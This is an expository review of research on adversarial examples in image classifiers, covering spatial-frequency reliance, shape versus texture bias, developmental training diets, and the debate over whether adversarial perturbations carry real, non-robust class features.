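Jo and Bengio asked how a network could do so well on new photographs and still fail on slightly altered ones. They suspected that training and test photographs share superficial statistics, so a network can score well on both without learning what the objects are. To test this, they altered CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers in two ways. One kept only the low frequencies, up to 11 cycles per image for CIFAR-10 and about 4 for SVHN. The other deleted a random 10% of the frequency components, the same ones in every image. The objects stayed easy to recognise, though Jo and Bengio judged this by eye.

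Jo and Bengio trained networks on one version of the images and tested them on all three. Accuracy differed by up to 28 percentage points between test sets. Networks trained on ordinary images did poorly on the low-frequency versions, where accuracy was sometimes more than 18 points lower. Increasing the number of layers from 92 to 200 barely helped. Training on all three versions together closed the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubted that it taught the network anything more abstract and compared it to adversarial training in that respect.

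The experiment is good evidence that networks depend on image statistics that matter little to people. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because the filters were not chosen to fool a particular network and they change an image much more than an imperceptible perturbation does. Jo and Bengio also point out that people see objects under widely varying conditions, so comparing them with a network trained on one kind of image is unfair.

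In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part (below 12 cycles per image) and a high-frequency part (above 12). They found eight test images for which a network misclassified the low-frequency part, even though it looked almost identical to the original, and correctly classified the high-frequency part, which people could barely see.

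They conclude that if people cannot perceive the high-frequency part of an image, removing it is an imperceptible change. Whenever the removal changes a correct answer, the filtered image is therefore an adversarial example. A network that needs the high frequencies to classify such an image correctly can't be both accurate and robust on it. The argument applies only if the perturbation budget is at least as large as the part removed, and eight selected images are weak evidence of how common such cases are.

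Wang and colleagues also trained networks on only the low or only the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images and tested them on ordinary images. Each network classified at least 93% of its training images correctly.

| Cut-off (cycles per image) | Test accuracy, trained on frequencies below it | Test accuracy, trained on frequencies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
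| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

Accuracy in the right-hand column is close to the 10% expected from guessing, but this doesn't show that fine detail carries no information about the class. The test images also contained strong low frequencies, which a network trained only on fine detail had never processed. These could easily have masked the signal it had learned.

Networks still learn low frequencies first in ordinary training. After one pass through the training images, Wang and colleagues' network correctly classified about 40% of them from only the frequencies below 4 cycles. The researchers suggest that a network learns broad forms first because these predict the class best, then adds finer detail to raise its accuracy. If so, standard networks use both broad forms and fine detail, and an attacker can alter whichever is easier to change.

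### The frequencies that attacks use

An attacker who can make only small changes to an image should make the ones the network is most sensitive to, so the frequencies in a perturbation are evidence of that sensitivity. Shao, Ren and colleagues used this to compare a set of ImageNet networks in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026). They attacked each network with PGD, split the successful perturbations into waves and added up the power at each frequency.

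For every network, the perturbations' power was lowest at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the highest. Most of the power was at high frequencies, though some was at lower ones. But random noise with the same power in every wave would also produce a rising curve, because an image has many more high-frequency waves than low-frequency ones and their powers are added up. The differences between networks are therefore more informative than the rise itself.

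Most of the networks in the comparison had "neural guidance", meaning that during training their second-to-last layer also had to match brain scans of people looking at pictures. Guidance from brain regions at later stages of visual processing made networks more resistant to attack. Guidance from unstructured noise, or from brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not have this effect.

The more robust a network was, the more of the perturbation's power lay between 28 and 56 cycles per image. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match perfectly, was 0.98. It was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles and −0.81 for the finest detail, between 56 and 112 cycles. The correlation was also negative, at −0.67, between 7 and 14 cycles, so the pattern was not simply that lower frequencies are better. Results were similar with other attacks and budgets.

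### The narrow band that people use

People use the band from 28 to 56 cycles to recognise objects. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* by adding noise to one frequency band at a time. If noise in a band makes objects hard to recognise, the viewer must have been using that band.

Subramanian and colleagues converted ImageNet photographs to greyscale and cut their contrast to a fifth of the original. They added noise of four strengths in seven frequency bands, each one octave wide (its highest frequency is twice its lowest). Fourteen people and 76 trained networks sorted the images into 16 categories. For each band, the researchers calculated the noise strength that reduced accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to these results and took its width at half its height as the width of the frequency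 band that the person or network used.

People used a band one octave wide, the same width earlier experiments had found for recognising letters. The networks' bands ranged from 2.3 octaves, for a vision transformer, to almost 6, for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise that was too fine or too coarse to affect people's recognition therefore still disrupted the networks. This may partly explain why a perturbation can fool a network without affecting a person.

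On a 224-pixel image, the human band consists of waves between 4 and 8 pixels long, which is fairly fine detail. So the difference between people and networks is not that people use a blurred outline and networks use everything else.

Earlier work, including *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), had suggested that a network's robustness is related to the frequencies it favours. Subramanian and colleagues found that the width and centre of a network's frequency band, together with the network's peak sensitivity to noise, accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias across the 76 networks. Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias, closer to that of people.

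Width and centre did not predict robustness across all the networks. Among the adversarially trained ones, the three properties accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness, but the relationship was reversed, and networks with wider bands were more robust. Stronger adversarial training steadily widened the band, taking it further from the human one.

Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing the band might make networks more robust, though they leave open whether the relationship is causal. Their results give this idea little support. The 66% is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the adversarially trained networks were copies of one design trained with different budgets. Any property that changes steadily with the training budget will predict robustness in such a group, whether or not it affects robustness. The attack also allowed changes of 0.1 per pixel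 value, more than six times the usual ImageNet limit, so modest differences in robustness among ordinary networks would not have shown up.

### Steering a network towards other frequencies

Shao and colleagues tested directly whether relying on certain frequencies makes a network robust by altering 30% or 50% of the training images. In the altered images, they left one band of frequencies intact and shifted each wave outside it by a random amount. This kept the power of every wave but destroyed the forms that the waves add up to, so only the intact band still showed the object. They then attacked the trained networks with a range of limits on the size of the perturbation.

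Steering networks towards the human band made them less robust, and stronger steering reduced robustness further. Steering them towards low frequencies left robustness unchanged or raised it slightly. Steering them towards both also made them less robust than ordinary networks, even though brain-guided networks had shifted towards both. The perturbations against the steered networks had more power in the intended bands, so the steering had worked.

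Shao and colleagues also scrambled only one band, to steer networks away from it. Scrambling the human band reduced robustness, but scrambling the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. When they filtered images instead of scrambling them, even the networks steered towards low frequencies became no more robust.

The size of the effects is also evidence against frequency as the main cause. Steering towards low frequencies shifted the spectrum of the perturbations far more than neural guidance had, but it improved robustness much less. Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift in brain-guided networks is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations. Steering, they say, teaches a network which frequencies to use but not what information to extract from them. The experiment contradicted the earlier suggestion, based on a correlation of 0.98, that the human band was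 the key to robustness.

Scrambled images are unnatural, and training on so many of them could harm a network for other reasons, which might explain part of the loss with the human band. But this doesn't support the idea that fine detail is the main cause, since networks that had come to rely much more on broad forms were still easy to fool.

### An infant's view of ImageNet

Frequency is only a rough stand-in for shape, so a more direct test is to train a network to recognise shapes and then attack it. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* by imitating how human eyesight develops. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. Lu and colleagues collected measurements of eyesight from birth to age 25 and altered the training images to match.

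Each pass through the training images represents one, two or four months of life, depending on the version. Early on, the images are heavily blurred and almost grey. To imitate poor contrast sensitivity, the program also splits each image into waves and deletes those with power below a threshold. As the simulated child ages, the blur and the threshold decrease and the colours return. Testing always uses sharp images.

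On 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. With four months per pass, the shape bias rose to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. With two months, the shape bias was 83%, but accuracy fell by 4.3 points. With one month, the shape bias reached 90%, within the human range. The shape bias was lower when the same alterations were presented in random order instead of in order of age.

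These networks also did better on a harder test, in which Lu and colleagues used pictures of natural scenes whose parts, such as clouds or trees, together form the outline of an object. The version with the highest shape bias named the hidden shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for the ordinary network and 14.3% for one trained on style-transferred images. Its shape bias is therefore more than an artefact of the cue-conflict test, so it is better suited than networks trained on style-transferred images to testing whether seeing shapes protects against attack.

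Under PGD, accuracy was 39% for the version with two months per pass and 11% for the ordinary network. That test allowed changes of at most 0.001 per pixel value, about a quarter of one brightness step. The usual ImageNet limit is almost 16 times as large. The study shows that an attacker has to make a somewhat larger change to fool the shape-trained network, but not that the network would withstand the attacks researchers normally use. Lu and colleagues call the method a competitive alternative to adversarial training, largely because it copes better with random noise and many other visible distortions, which are a different problem from imperceptible attacks.

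It's also unclear whether the greater shape bias caused the robustness. Lu and colleagues trained networks with only one of the three alterations at a time, and the contrast threshold contributed most to both shape bias and robustness. It gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for blur. The threshold deletes the faintest waves in each image, broad or fine, which a small perturbation could most easily overwrite. A network trained without them may become a little more robust because it never learns to depend on faint signals, and the higher shape bias may be a second effect of the same training.

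### Shape without robustness, and robustness without shape

Kihara and colleagues separated the two more clearly. They took a network trained on ImageNet pictures recorded with an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness and so picks up contours well. They then used distillation, training a second network on ordinary photographs to give answers similar to the first network's as well as the correct labels. In the cue-conflict test, the second network's shape bias was 37.5%, compared with 21.2% for an ordinary network.

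It was also more accurate under attacks of up to 1/255, the largest budget they tried. But when they repeated the experiment with five network designs, two attacks and three budgets, distillation helped in only 19 of the 30 combinations. Most of the exceptions involved the two largest networks, and in one case accuracy under attack fell by more than 20 points. When they used a longer, more modern training recipe, the distilled network was still better at recognising drawings but no longer more accurate under attack.

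The table compares networks trained by different methods. One of the other networks learned from an imitation of event data, made by subtracting two altered versions of the same grey picture, and another had adversarial training. The table gives each network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on drawings of the same classes, which contain little texture. The last column is the area under the curve of accuracy against PGD attack strength, so a higher number means a more robust network.

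| Training | Photographs | Drawings | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 23.7% | 6.2 |
| Distilled from event-camera data | 69.7% | 28.1% | 8.9 |
| Distilled from imitation event data | 71.8% | 20.5% | 10.2 |
| Adversarial | 66.0% | 21.3% | 24.1 |

The network distilled from imitation data was more robust than the one distilled from real event data, but it was worse at recognising drawings than a network with ordinary training. The adversarially trained network was by far the most robust, yet its accuracy on drawings was 32% of its accuracy on photographs, the same share as with ordinary training. A network can evidently gain a lot of robustness without getting better at recognising objects from their outlines. Kihara and colleagues conclude that the gain in robustness does not specifically require event data.

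Results from the 76 networks that Subramanian and colleagues tested are consistent with this. Vision transformers and very large convolutional networks had a much higher shape bias than the rest, but most networks without adversarial training still did poorly under attack. The attack was so strong that these results rule out only a large benefit from shape bias.

### Does adversarial training make networks go by shape?

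If robustness and shape bias are connected, robustness could also increase shape bias. Doshi and colleagues found that adversarial training raises shape bias. Adversarial training also changes which frequencies networks use. Wang and colleagues found that the finest detail affected their adversarially trained network less than an ordinary one, and Subramanian and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues in which robust networks relied mainly on low frequencies.

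We would expect this because the attacker in adversarial training keeps overwriting whatever a small change can overwrite, including much of the fine texture in a photograph, which is faint. The network therefore does better if it depends on something else. The strong edges of an outline are harder to erase, so they become relatively more important, and the network more often classifies by shape when shape and texture conflict.

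Adversarially trained networks still don't see shapes as people do. Adversarial training hardly helped networks with Doshi and colleagues' rearranged animals, and Lu and colleagues report that it did not bring shape bias close to the human level. It also widened the band of frequencies that networks use, although a narrower band generally goes with a higher shape bias. Most likely, adversarial training stops networks from using faint patterns, some of which are textures, and this raises their shape bias. Training for shape by other means has produced, at best, small gains in robustness to small perturbations.

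### When an unaltered photograph fools a classifier

Reliance on texture better explains a different kind of error. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs, called "natural adversarial examples", that networks misclassify with high confidence. Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, noticed that many of these photographs are heavily textured. For example, those that a ResNet-50 labelled "honeycomb" showed quite different things but all had similar patterns.

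To study this, they put pictures of 56 kinds of texture, with no objects in them, through a network and recorded which object classes it chose. The network gave more than 25,000 of these pictures an object label with over 96% confidence. They used the results to calculate how strongly the network associates each texture with each class, such as stripes with "zebra". They then assigned each real photograph the texture whose typical class predictions were most like the network's predictions for that photograph.

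On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy was up to 66% higher when a photograph had the dominant texture for its class than when it had another. More than 90% of the photographs in ImageNet-A had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class. Hoak and colleagues conclude that texture bias explains why the ImageNet-A photographs fool networks.

The 90% figure is partly circular because the method infers the texture from the network's own predictions. If a network confidently labels a photograph "honeycomb", the method tends to assign a texture that goes with honeycombs. A misclassified photograph will then nearly always seem to have the wrong texture, whatever caused the mistake. Hoak and colleagues checked the method by asking ten students to choose the best of four textures for ordinary ImageNet photographs. The students agreed with the method 61% of the time, compared with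 25% for guessing. Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". The assigned textures are therefore often visible in the photographs, but the method is too unreliable to support a figure as precise as 90% for photographs the network misclassifies.

Reliance on texture could explain every error on ImageNet-A without explaining imperceptible attacks. The misleading texture in those photographs is visible. An insect on a wire mesh, for example, is surrounded by a honeycomb-like pattern, so a network that relies on texture makes an understandable mistake. In an attacked photograph of a cat, the fur looks unchanged to people, so a classifier that relied on fur as people see it should still label the photograph "cat". If these attacks involve texture at all, they must involve patterns much fainter than the ones people recognise as fur, mesh or elephant skin.

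## Do the perturbations carry real information about the class that people cannot see?

The perturbation that makes a network label a cat "dog" looks like faint noise to a person. It may be noise that affects the network only because of some flaw in what the network learned. Or it may resemble something that photographs of dogs really contain but people don't notice, in which case the network has learned a true fact about dogs. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued for the second view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They trained a network on pictures in which only the perturbations matched the labels, and it classified ordinary photographs far better than chance.

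### What makes a feature robust

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image is. They rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all images. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature *f* is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

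It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Δ(*x*) is the set of allowed changes, and "inf" is the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition, but an attacker can push its average agreement below zero, so that the feature indicates the wrong class more than the right one.

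Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out what an attack does to a feature that is a weighted sum of pixel values. Under an L2 budget of *ε*,

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert}{s}$$

where ‖*a*‖ is the Euclidean length of the list of weights and *s* is the standard deviation of the weighted sum across images. Suppose the weights have length 1 and the budget is 0.5. If photographs vary a lot in this direction, with a standard deviation of 5, the attack costs the feature 0.1. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the attack costs it 10, and no feature has a usefulness above 1. The faint directions in which Prach and Lampert found so much information about CIFAR-10 classes are therefore non-robust by this definition.

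Goh plotted how useful and how robust each principal component of CIFAR-10 is for telling trucks from frogs. No single component was both clearly useful and non-robust. But he could build such a feature by adding up many faint components, giving each the sign of its slight correlation with the label. A useful non-robust feature may therefore combine many weak signals rather than consist of a single hidden pattern.

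### One strong clue and thousands of weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had already described a simple problem with this structure. Each example has one strong number, either +1 or −1, that matches the label *y* with probability *p*, for instance 95%. It also has *d* weak numbers, each equal to *ηy* plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, where *η* is tiny.

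If *d* is 10,000 and *η* is 0.03, the sign of a single weak number matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on this average because it matches the label more often than the strong number does. But an attacker who may change every number by 0.06 can shift the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign right only 0.13% of the time and hardly affects the strong number.

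Tsipras and colleagues prove that when *ε* is at least 2*η*, any classifier with a clean accuracy of 1 − *δ* has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When *p* is 95%, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. The strong number is wrong in 5% of examples, so a classifier that misclassifies only 1% of all examples must use the weak numbers to get at least four-fifths of that 5% right. The attacker can take an example whose strong number is right and shift its weak numbers until they have exactly the distribution of the other class. The classifier cannot distinguish the result from an unaltered example of the other class whose strong number is wrong, so it misclassifies at least four-fifths of these altered examples. A classifier that uses only the strong number is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

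The limit holds even with unlimited training data. In the two-cloud model of Schmidt and colleagues, averaging enough examples gives a classifier that is both accurate and robust, but here more examples only improve the estimate of how useful the weak numbers are. Adversarial training does help. For weak numbers that are slightly more informative, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear method ends up above 99% clean accuracy and below 1% robust accuracy, while the same method trained against the attack gets *p* on both.

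Tsipras and colleagues found some of the same behaviour in real images. With few training examples, adversarial training could raise accuracy on clean images, especially on MNIST. As the training set grew, adversarially trained networks became less accurate on clean images than standard ones, as expected if a larger set lets a standard network learn weak clues that adversarial training rules out. Tsipras and colleagues also trained linear classifiers only on MNIST features that correlated well with the label. These classifiers were robust without adversarial training, and adding weaker features made them more accurate but less robust.

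### Doesn't human vision combine both?

As Prach and Lampert argued, human vision suggests that an accurate and robust classifier for photographs is possible. The theorem rules out such a classifier for the artificial problem it covers.

Tsipras and colleagues answer this objection in two ways. First, human vision may be less accurate than supposed, since networks score higher than people on some image benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. Second, even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, standard training may produce one that depends on non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but training with any standard loss leads to an accurate, non-robust one.

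The second answer is better. The theorem's trade-off comes from assuming that the strong clue is sometimes wrong, and nobody knows how often the robust features in photographs are wrong. On CIFAR-10, the most robust networks were about 8 points less accurate on clean images than a standard network in 2017, and less than 2 points below that same network in 2024. Most of the early loss was therefore avoidable, although a standard network trained with as much extra data would also do better. Even if photographs involve no trade-off, non-robust features can still explain why standard networks are easy to fool.

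*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) treats the trade-off more generally. It derives a bound in which the difference between clean and robust accuracy depends only on how useful the non-robust features are, so the difference vanishes if there are no such features. It leaves open how to identify these features and how to replace them without losing accuracy. The result is mathematical and adds no evidence about photographs.

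### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

To test whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. For each training image, they chose a target class and used PGD to find a perturbation, with an L2 length of at most 0.5, that made the network assign the image to that class. They then labeled the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the perturbed photographs look normal and most of their labels look wrong. Finally, the researchers trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

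They chose the target classes in two ways. In one version the target was random, so what a person sees in the image had almost no relation to its label. In the other, each class had a fixed target, so every cat was labeled "deer", for example, and every deer "dog". They also ran both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broader ones such as dog, bird and insect, with a perturbation budget of 3.

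| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with fixed new labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7% accuracy with fixed labels is the most informative result, though it is one of the lowest. The visible features in that training set are paired with the wrong labels, so a network that learned what cats look like would label a cat in the test set "deer". The new network gave this kind of answer for 16.2% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, but it gave the correct answer for 43.7%, which it could have learned only from the perturbations.

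As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations against an adversarially trained network instead. Perturbations of the allowed size rarely change such a network's output, so they should add little evidence of the target class. A network trained on these images with fixed labels classified 5.8% of ordinary test photographs correctly and assigned 65.5% the label that training had paired with their visible content. The original result also appeared on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the networks trained on random and fixed labels reached 55% and 44% accuracy, respectively.

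Going by the list of classes, about 58% of the pictures in Restricted ImageNet are dogs, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would do nearly as well as the 64.4% achieved there. But the fixed relabelling gave the dogs a different label, so the training set did not encourage that answer.

### Removing what a robust network does not use

If non-robust features make standard networks vulnerable, standard training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with an adversarially trained network, whose last layer before the class scores presumably responds mainly to robust features. For each training photograph, they picked another photograph at random and adjusted its pixels until this layer responded to it much as it did to the training photograph. They gave the adjusted image the training photograph's label. Any feature that the robust network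 did not use came from the randomly picked photograph, so it should not predict the label.

They made a second set the same way from a standard network, then gave new networks standard training on each set and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Under attack, L2 budget 0.25 | Under attack, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
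| Standard, images matched to a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images matched to a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. The network design and training procedure stayed the same, so they can't be the only causes of standard networks' vulnerability.

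The network in the third row is still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of this gap comes from the difference between adjusted and ordinary images. Under the weaker attack, accuracy was 77% on the adjusted training images, 62% on adjusted test images and 48% on ordinary ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack. At an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 18.9%, close to the original figure. With L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 limit, they report 12.4% in one test and 3.5% in another that used a different source network. They conclude that changing the data is not enough to make a network robust. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, had already said that they did not consider the data set the only cause.

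### Why different networks make the same mistake

A shortage of data does not readily explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks that share no training images. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, compares such networks to programs that different people wrote in a hurry. Those programs will have bugs, but they are unlikely to have the same bug. Yet a network fooled by another network's adversarial example often gives it the same wrong class as the other network did.

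Non-robust features can explain why a perturbation made to fool one network also fools others. If photographs of dogs contain a faint pattern that photographs of cats lack, any two large samples will contain it, and two networks trained on them will probably both learn it. In Tsipras and colleagues' model, all classifiers trained on enough data weight the weak numbers in the same direction. Shifting every weak number towards the wrong class therefore fools all of them, even if they learned from different examples.

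Some network designs may be better than others at learning the features that a ResNet-50 uses. Ilyas and colleagues also predicted that these designs would learn more from the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50, and would be fooled more often by perturbations made against a ResNet-50. They trained five designs on the images with fixed labels, and the designs that were more accurate on ordinary photographs were also fooled more often by transferred attacks. Five designs are few, and a design could resemble a ResNet-50 in other ways that affect both results, but the prediction was specific and could easily have failed.

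### Perturbations that teach nothing

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduced six comments on the paper, which the online journal Distill published in August 2019 with replies from the paper's authors. One comment, by Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, supported the idea that useful signals can be meaningless to people. It showed that networks can learn to classify photographs from their high frequencies alone.

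In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) tried to make perturbations with no useful signal. He designed the attack to make one network choose the target class while ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, still gave the correct class. He then repeated the experiment with fixed new labels, using ResNet-18 networks and changes of up to 8/255.

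| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success against the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Success against a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Trained on the relabelled images: correct answers on ordinary photographs | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Trained on the relabelled images: answers matching the visible content | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network almost every time but rarely fooled a new one, and a network trained on the perturbed images learned only from the visible content. He calls the perturbations bugs, meaning flaws in one classifier that correspond to nothing in the data. The second goal might have hidden a useful signal by strengthening features of the original class, but whatever fooled the attacked network still had no effect on the others.

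Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to say that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that some do, so removing the bugs from a network will not make it robust. They added that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link with transfer, since networks learned nothing from the perturbations that did not transfer. When they added his data set to their comparison of five designs, it fell on the same trend line.

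Both claims are correct. The relabelling experiment proves that perturbations from an ordinary attack contain a signal that helps classify new photographs. It does not prove that every perturbation contains one, or that such signals are the only reason attacks succeed. Nakkiran's attack succeeded on nearly every image within the usual limit on perturbation size, so bugs are common in standard networks and would need a separate explanation. One possible source is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

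In a less noticed result from the ordinary PGD column, Nakkiran's new network gave the correct answer less often than the answer that matched the visible content, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues had found. With L2 perturbations of length 2.5, five times the original limit, correct answers were again more common, at 33.2% against 27.3%. The useful signal appeared in both repetitions, but whether a network learns more from it than from the visible content depends on the details of the attack and the training.

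Nakkiran also constructed a problem without any faint clues. Each image is all black or all white (pixel values near −1 or +1) with slight random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image. The network had been robust after its first pass through the training images. Engstrom and colleagues accept that this shows overfitting can cause adversarial examples, and note that the network stays robust when no labels are wrong.

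### Could visible features have leaked into the perturbations?

An attack on a standard network may also slightly change robust features. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which is robust because an attacker can change it by only 0.1. After random relabelling, the feature has no correlation with the new labels. But if the attacker moves it by 0.1 towards each new label, it has a small correlation, from which a network could learn to tell cats from dogs. The new network's success would then partly reflect ordinary visible features.

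Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage. He trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images using only ten features taken from a robust linear classifier. He could verify mathematically that these features were robust. With random labels, the new classifier correctly classified 23.5% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. Ilyas and colleagues' network had scored 63.3%, so leaked robust features could explain a substantial part of that result. They might explain even more, because Goh tested only linear features.

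With fixed labels, Goh's classifier scored 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the fixed version partly to rule out leakage. In that version, robust features start out strongly correlated with the wrong class, and a small perturbation can't reverse them. Goh agreed that the result with fixed labels was better supported and that non-robust features plausibly explain most of it.

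His other comment is that the definition of a useful non-robust feature includes some features that contain no hidden evidence about the class. An example is a mixture of a useful, robust feature, such as a measure of fur, and a useless one that an attacker can easily change. The mixture still correlates with the label because of the fur, but an attacker can reverse that correlation by changing the useless part. Nakkiran similarly complains that every data set has non-robust features under this definition, so saying that a particular data set has them is uninformative.

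Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition allows such mixtures but argue that the experiment rules them out. Perturbing a mixture would change only its useless part, so with fixed relabelling, a network would learn to associate cat fur with the label "deer" and would fail on ordinary photographs. The network did much better than chance on them, so the perturbations must have contained class information of their own, which the definition does not require.

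### Learning from another network's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even without perturbations. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, after which it was right about 63% of the time. He then trained a new network on just the 18,768 training photographs the first network got wrong, labelled with the first network's wrong answers. The new network classified 49.7% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

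In another version, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing as digits, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures with these labels reached 91% accuracy on digits. Wallace concludes that a trained network's labels contain information about that network, which a new network can use to reconstruct part of what the first had learned. He sees the relabelling experiment as another case of this process, called distillation.

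Engstrom and colleagues largely agree. Their new networks could differ in design from the original, so they could not have copied its weights, only the features it uses. If those features were flaws unrelated to real photographs, the new networks would not have classified real photographs well. Engstrom and colleagues add that Nakkiran's relabelled images also matched the attacked network's answers but taught a new network nothing useful, so matching answers alone can't be enough to teach a network useful features.

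Distillation weakens the evidence from random relabelling. In the two-cloud example with 10,000 numbers, the classifier trained on a single example has weights that are mostly random error. One can perturb examples to fool this classifier and give them random new labels. A new classifier trained on many of these perturbed examples would recover the signs of the first one's weights, including the errors. These errors largely cancel on unaltered examples, so the new classifier would label more than 99.99% of them correctly. Random relabelling can therefore succeed even when the original classifier is vulnerable because it had too little data.

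Fixed relabelling has the opposite outcome in the same example. The attacker can change each number by only 0.5, but the class mean is 1, so the average of the relabelled examples still points to the wrong class and the new classifier gets almost every unaltered example wrong. But in Tsipras and colleagues' model, the attack reverses all the weak numbers, and a classifier trained on the relabelled examples can do well. The 43.7% on CIFAR-10 is therefore much harder to explain by a shortage of data than the 63.3%.

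Ilyas and colleagues accept part of the data explanation. Adversarial training makes a network ignore non-robust features, which leaves less usable information in each image. The network should therefore need more images to reach the same accuracy, as Schmidt and colleagues found.

### Do other ways of learning use these features?

All these experiments trained networks to predict class labels. Li and colleagues argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways. They tested three methods that need no labels: contrastive learning (used by SimCLR), diffusion modelling, and masked image modelling, in which a network learns to fill in missing patches.

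Li and colleagues used images like those in the companion experiment, matched to either a robust or a standard network. They used each method to train a network on these images, then trained a linear classifier on the network's internal responses and tested the classifier on ordinary photographs. They report accuracy as a share of the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary training images. The results below are for TinyImageNet.

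| Training method | Images matched to a robust network | Images matched to a standard network |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 88% | 65% |
| Diffusion modelling | 86% | 14% |
| Contrastive learning | 78% | 7% |

Non-robust features were useful mainly to the network trained on labels. Li and colleagues conclude that these features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training, rather than real features.

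That conclusion goes further than the results. An image matched to a standard network looks much like the random photograph it started from, plus a faint pattern that carries the class information. A method that learns without labels, by filling in patches or removing noise, is likely to learn the visible content, which is unrelated to the label, and little of the faint pattern. It could fail in this way even if the pattern were excellent evidence of the class. Ilyas and colleagues define usefulness as correlation with the label, and by that definition the features are still useful. Li and colleagues also did not repeat the relabelling experiment, so the result with fixed labels stands.

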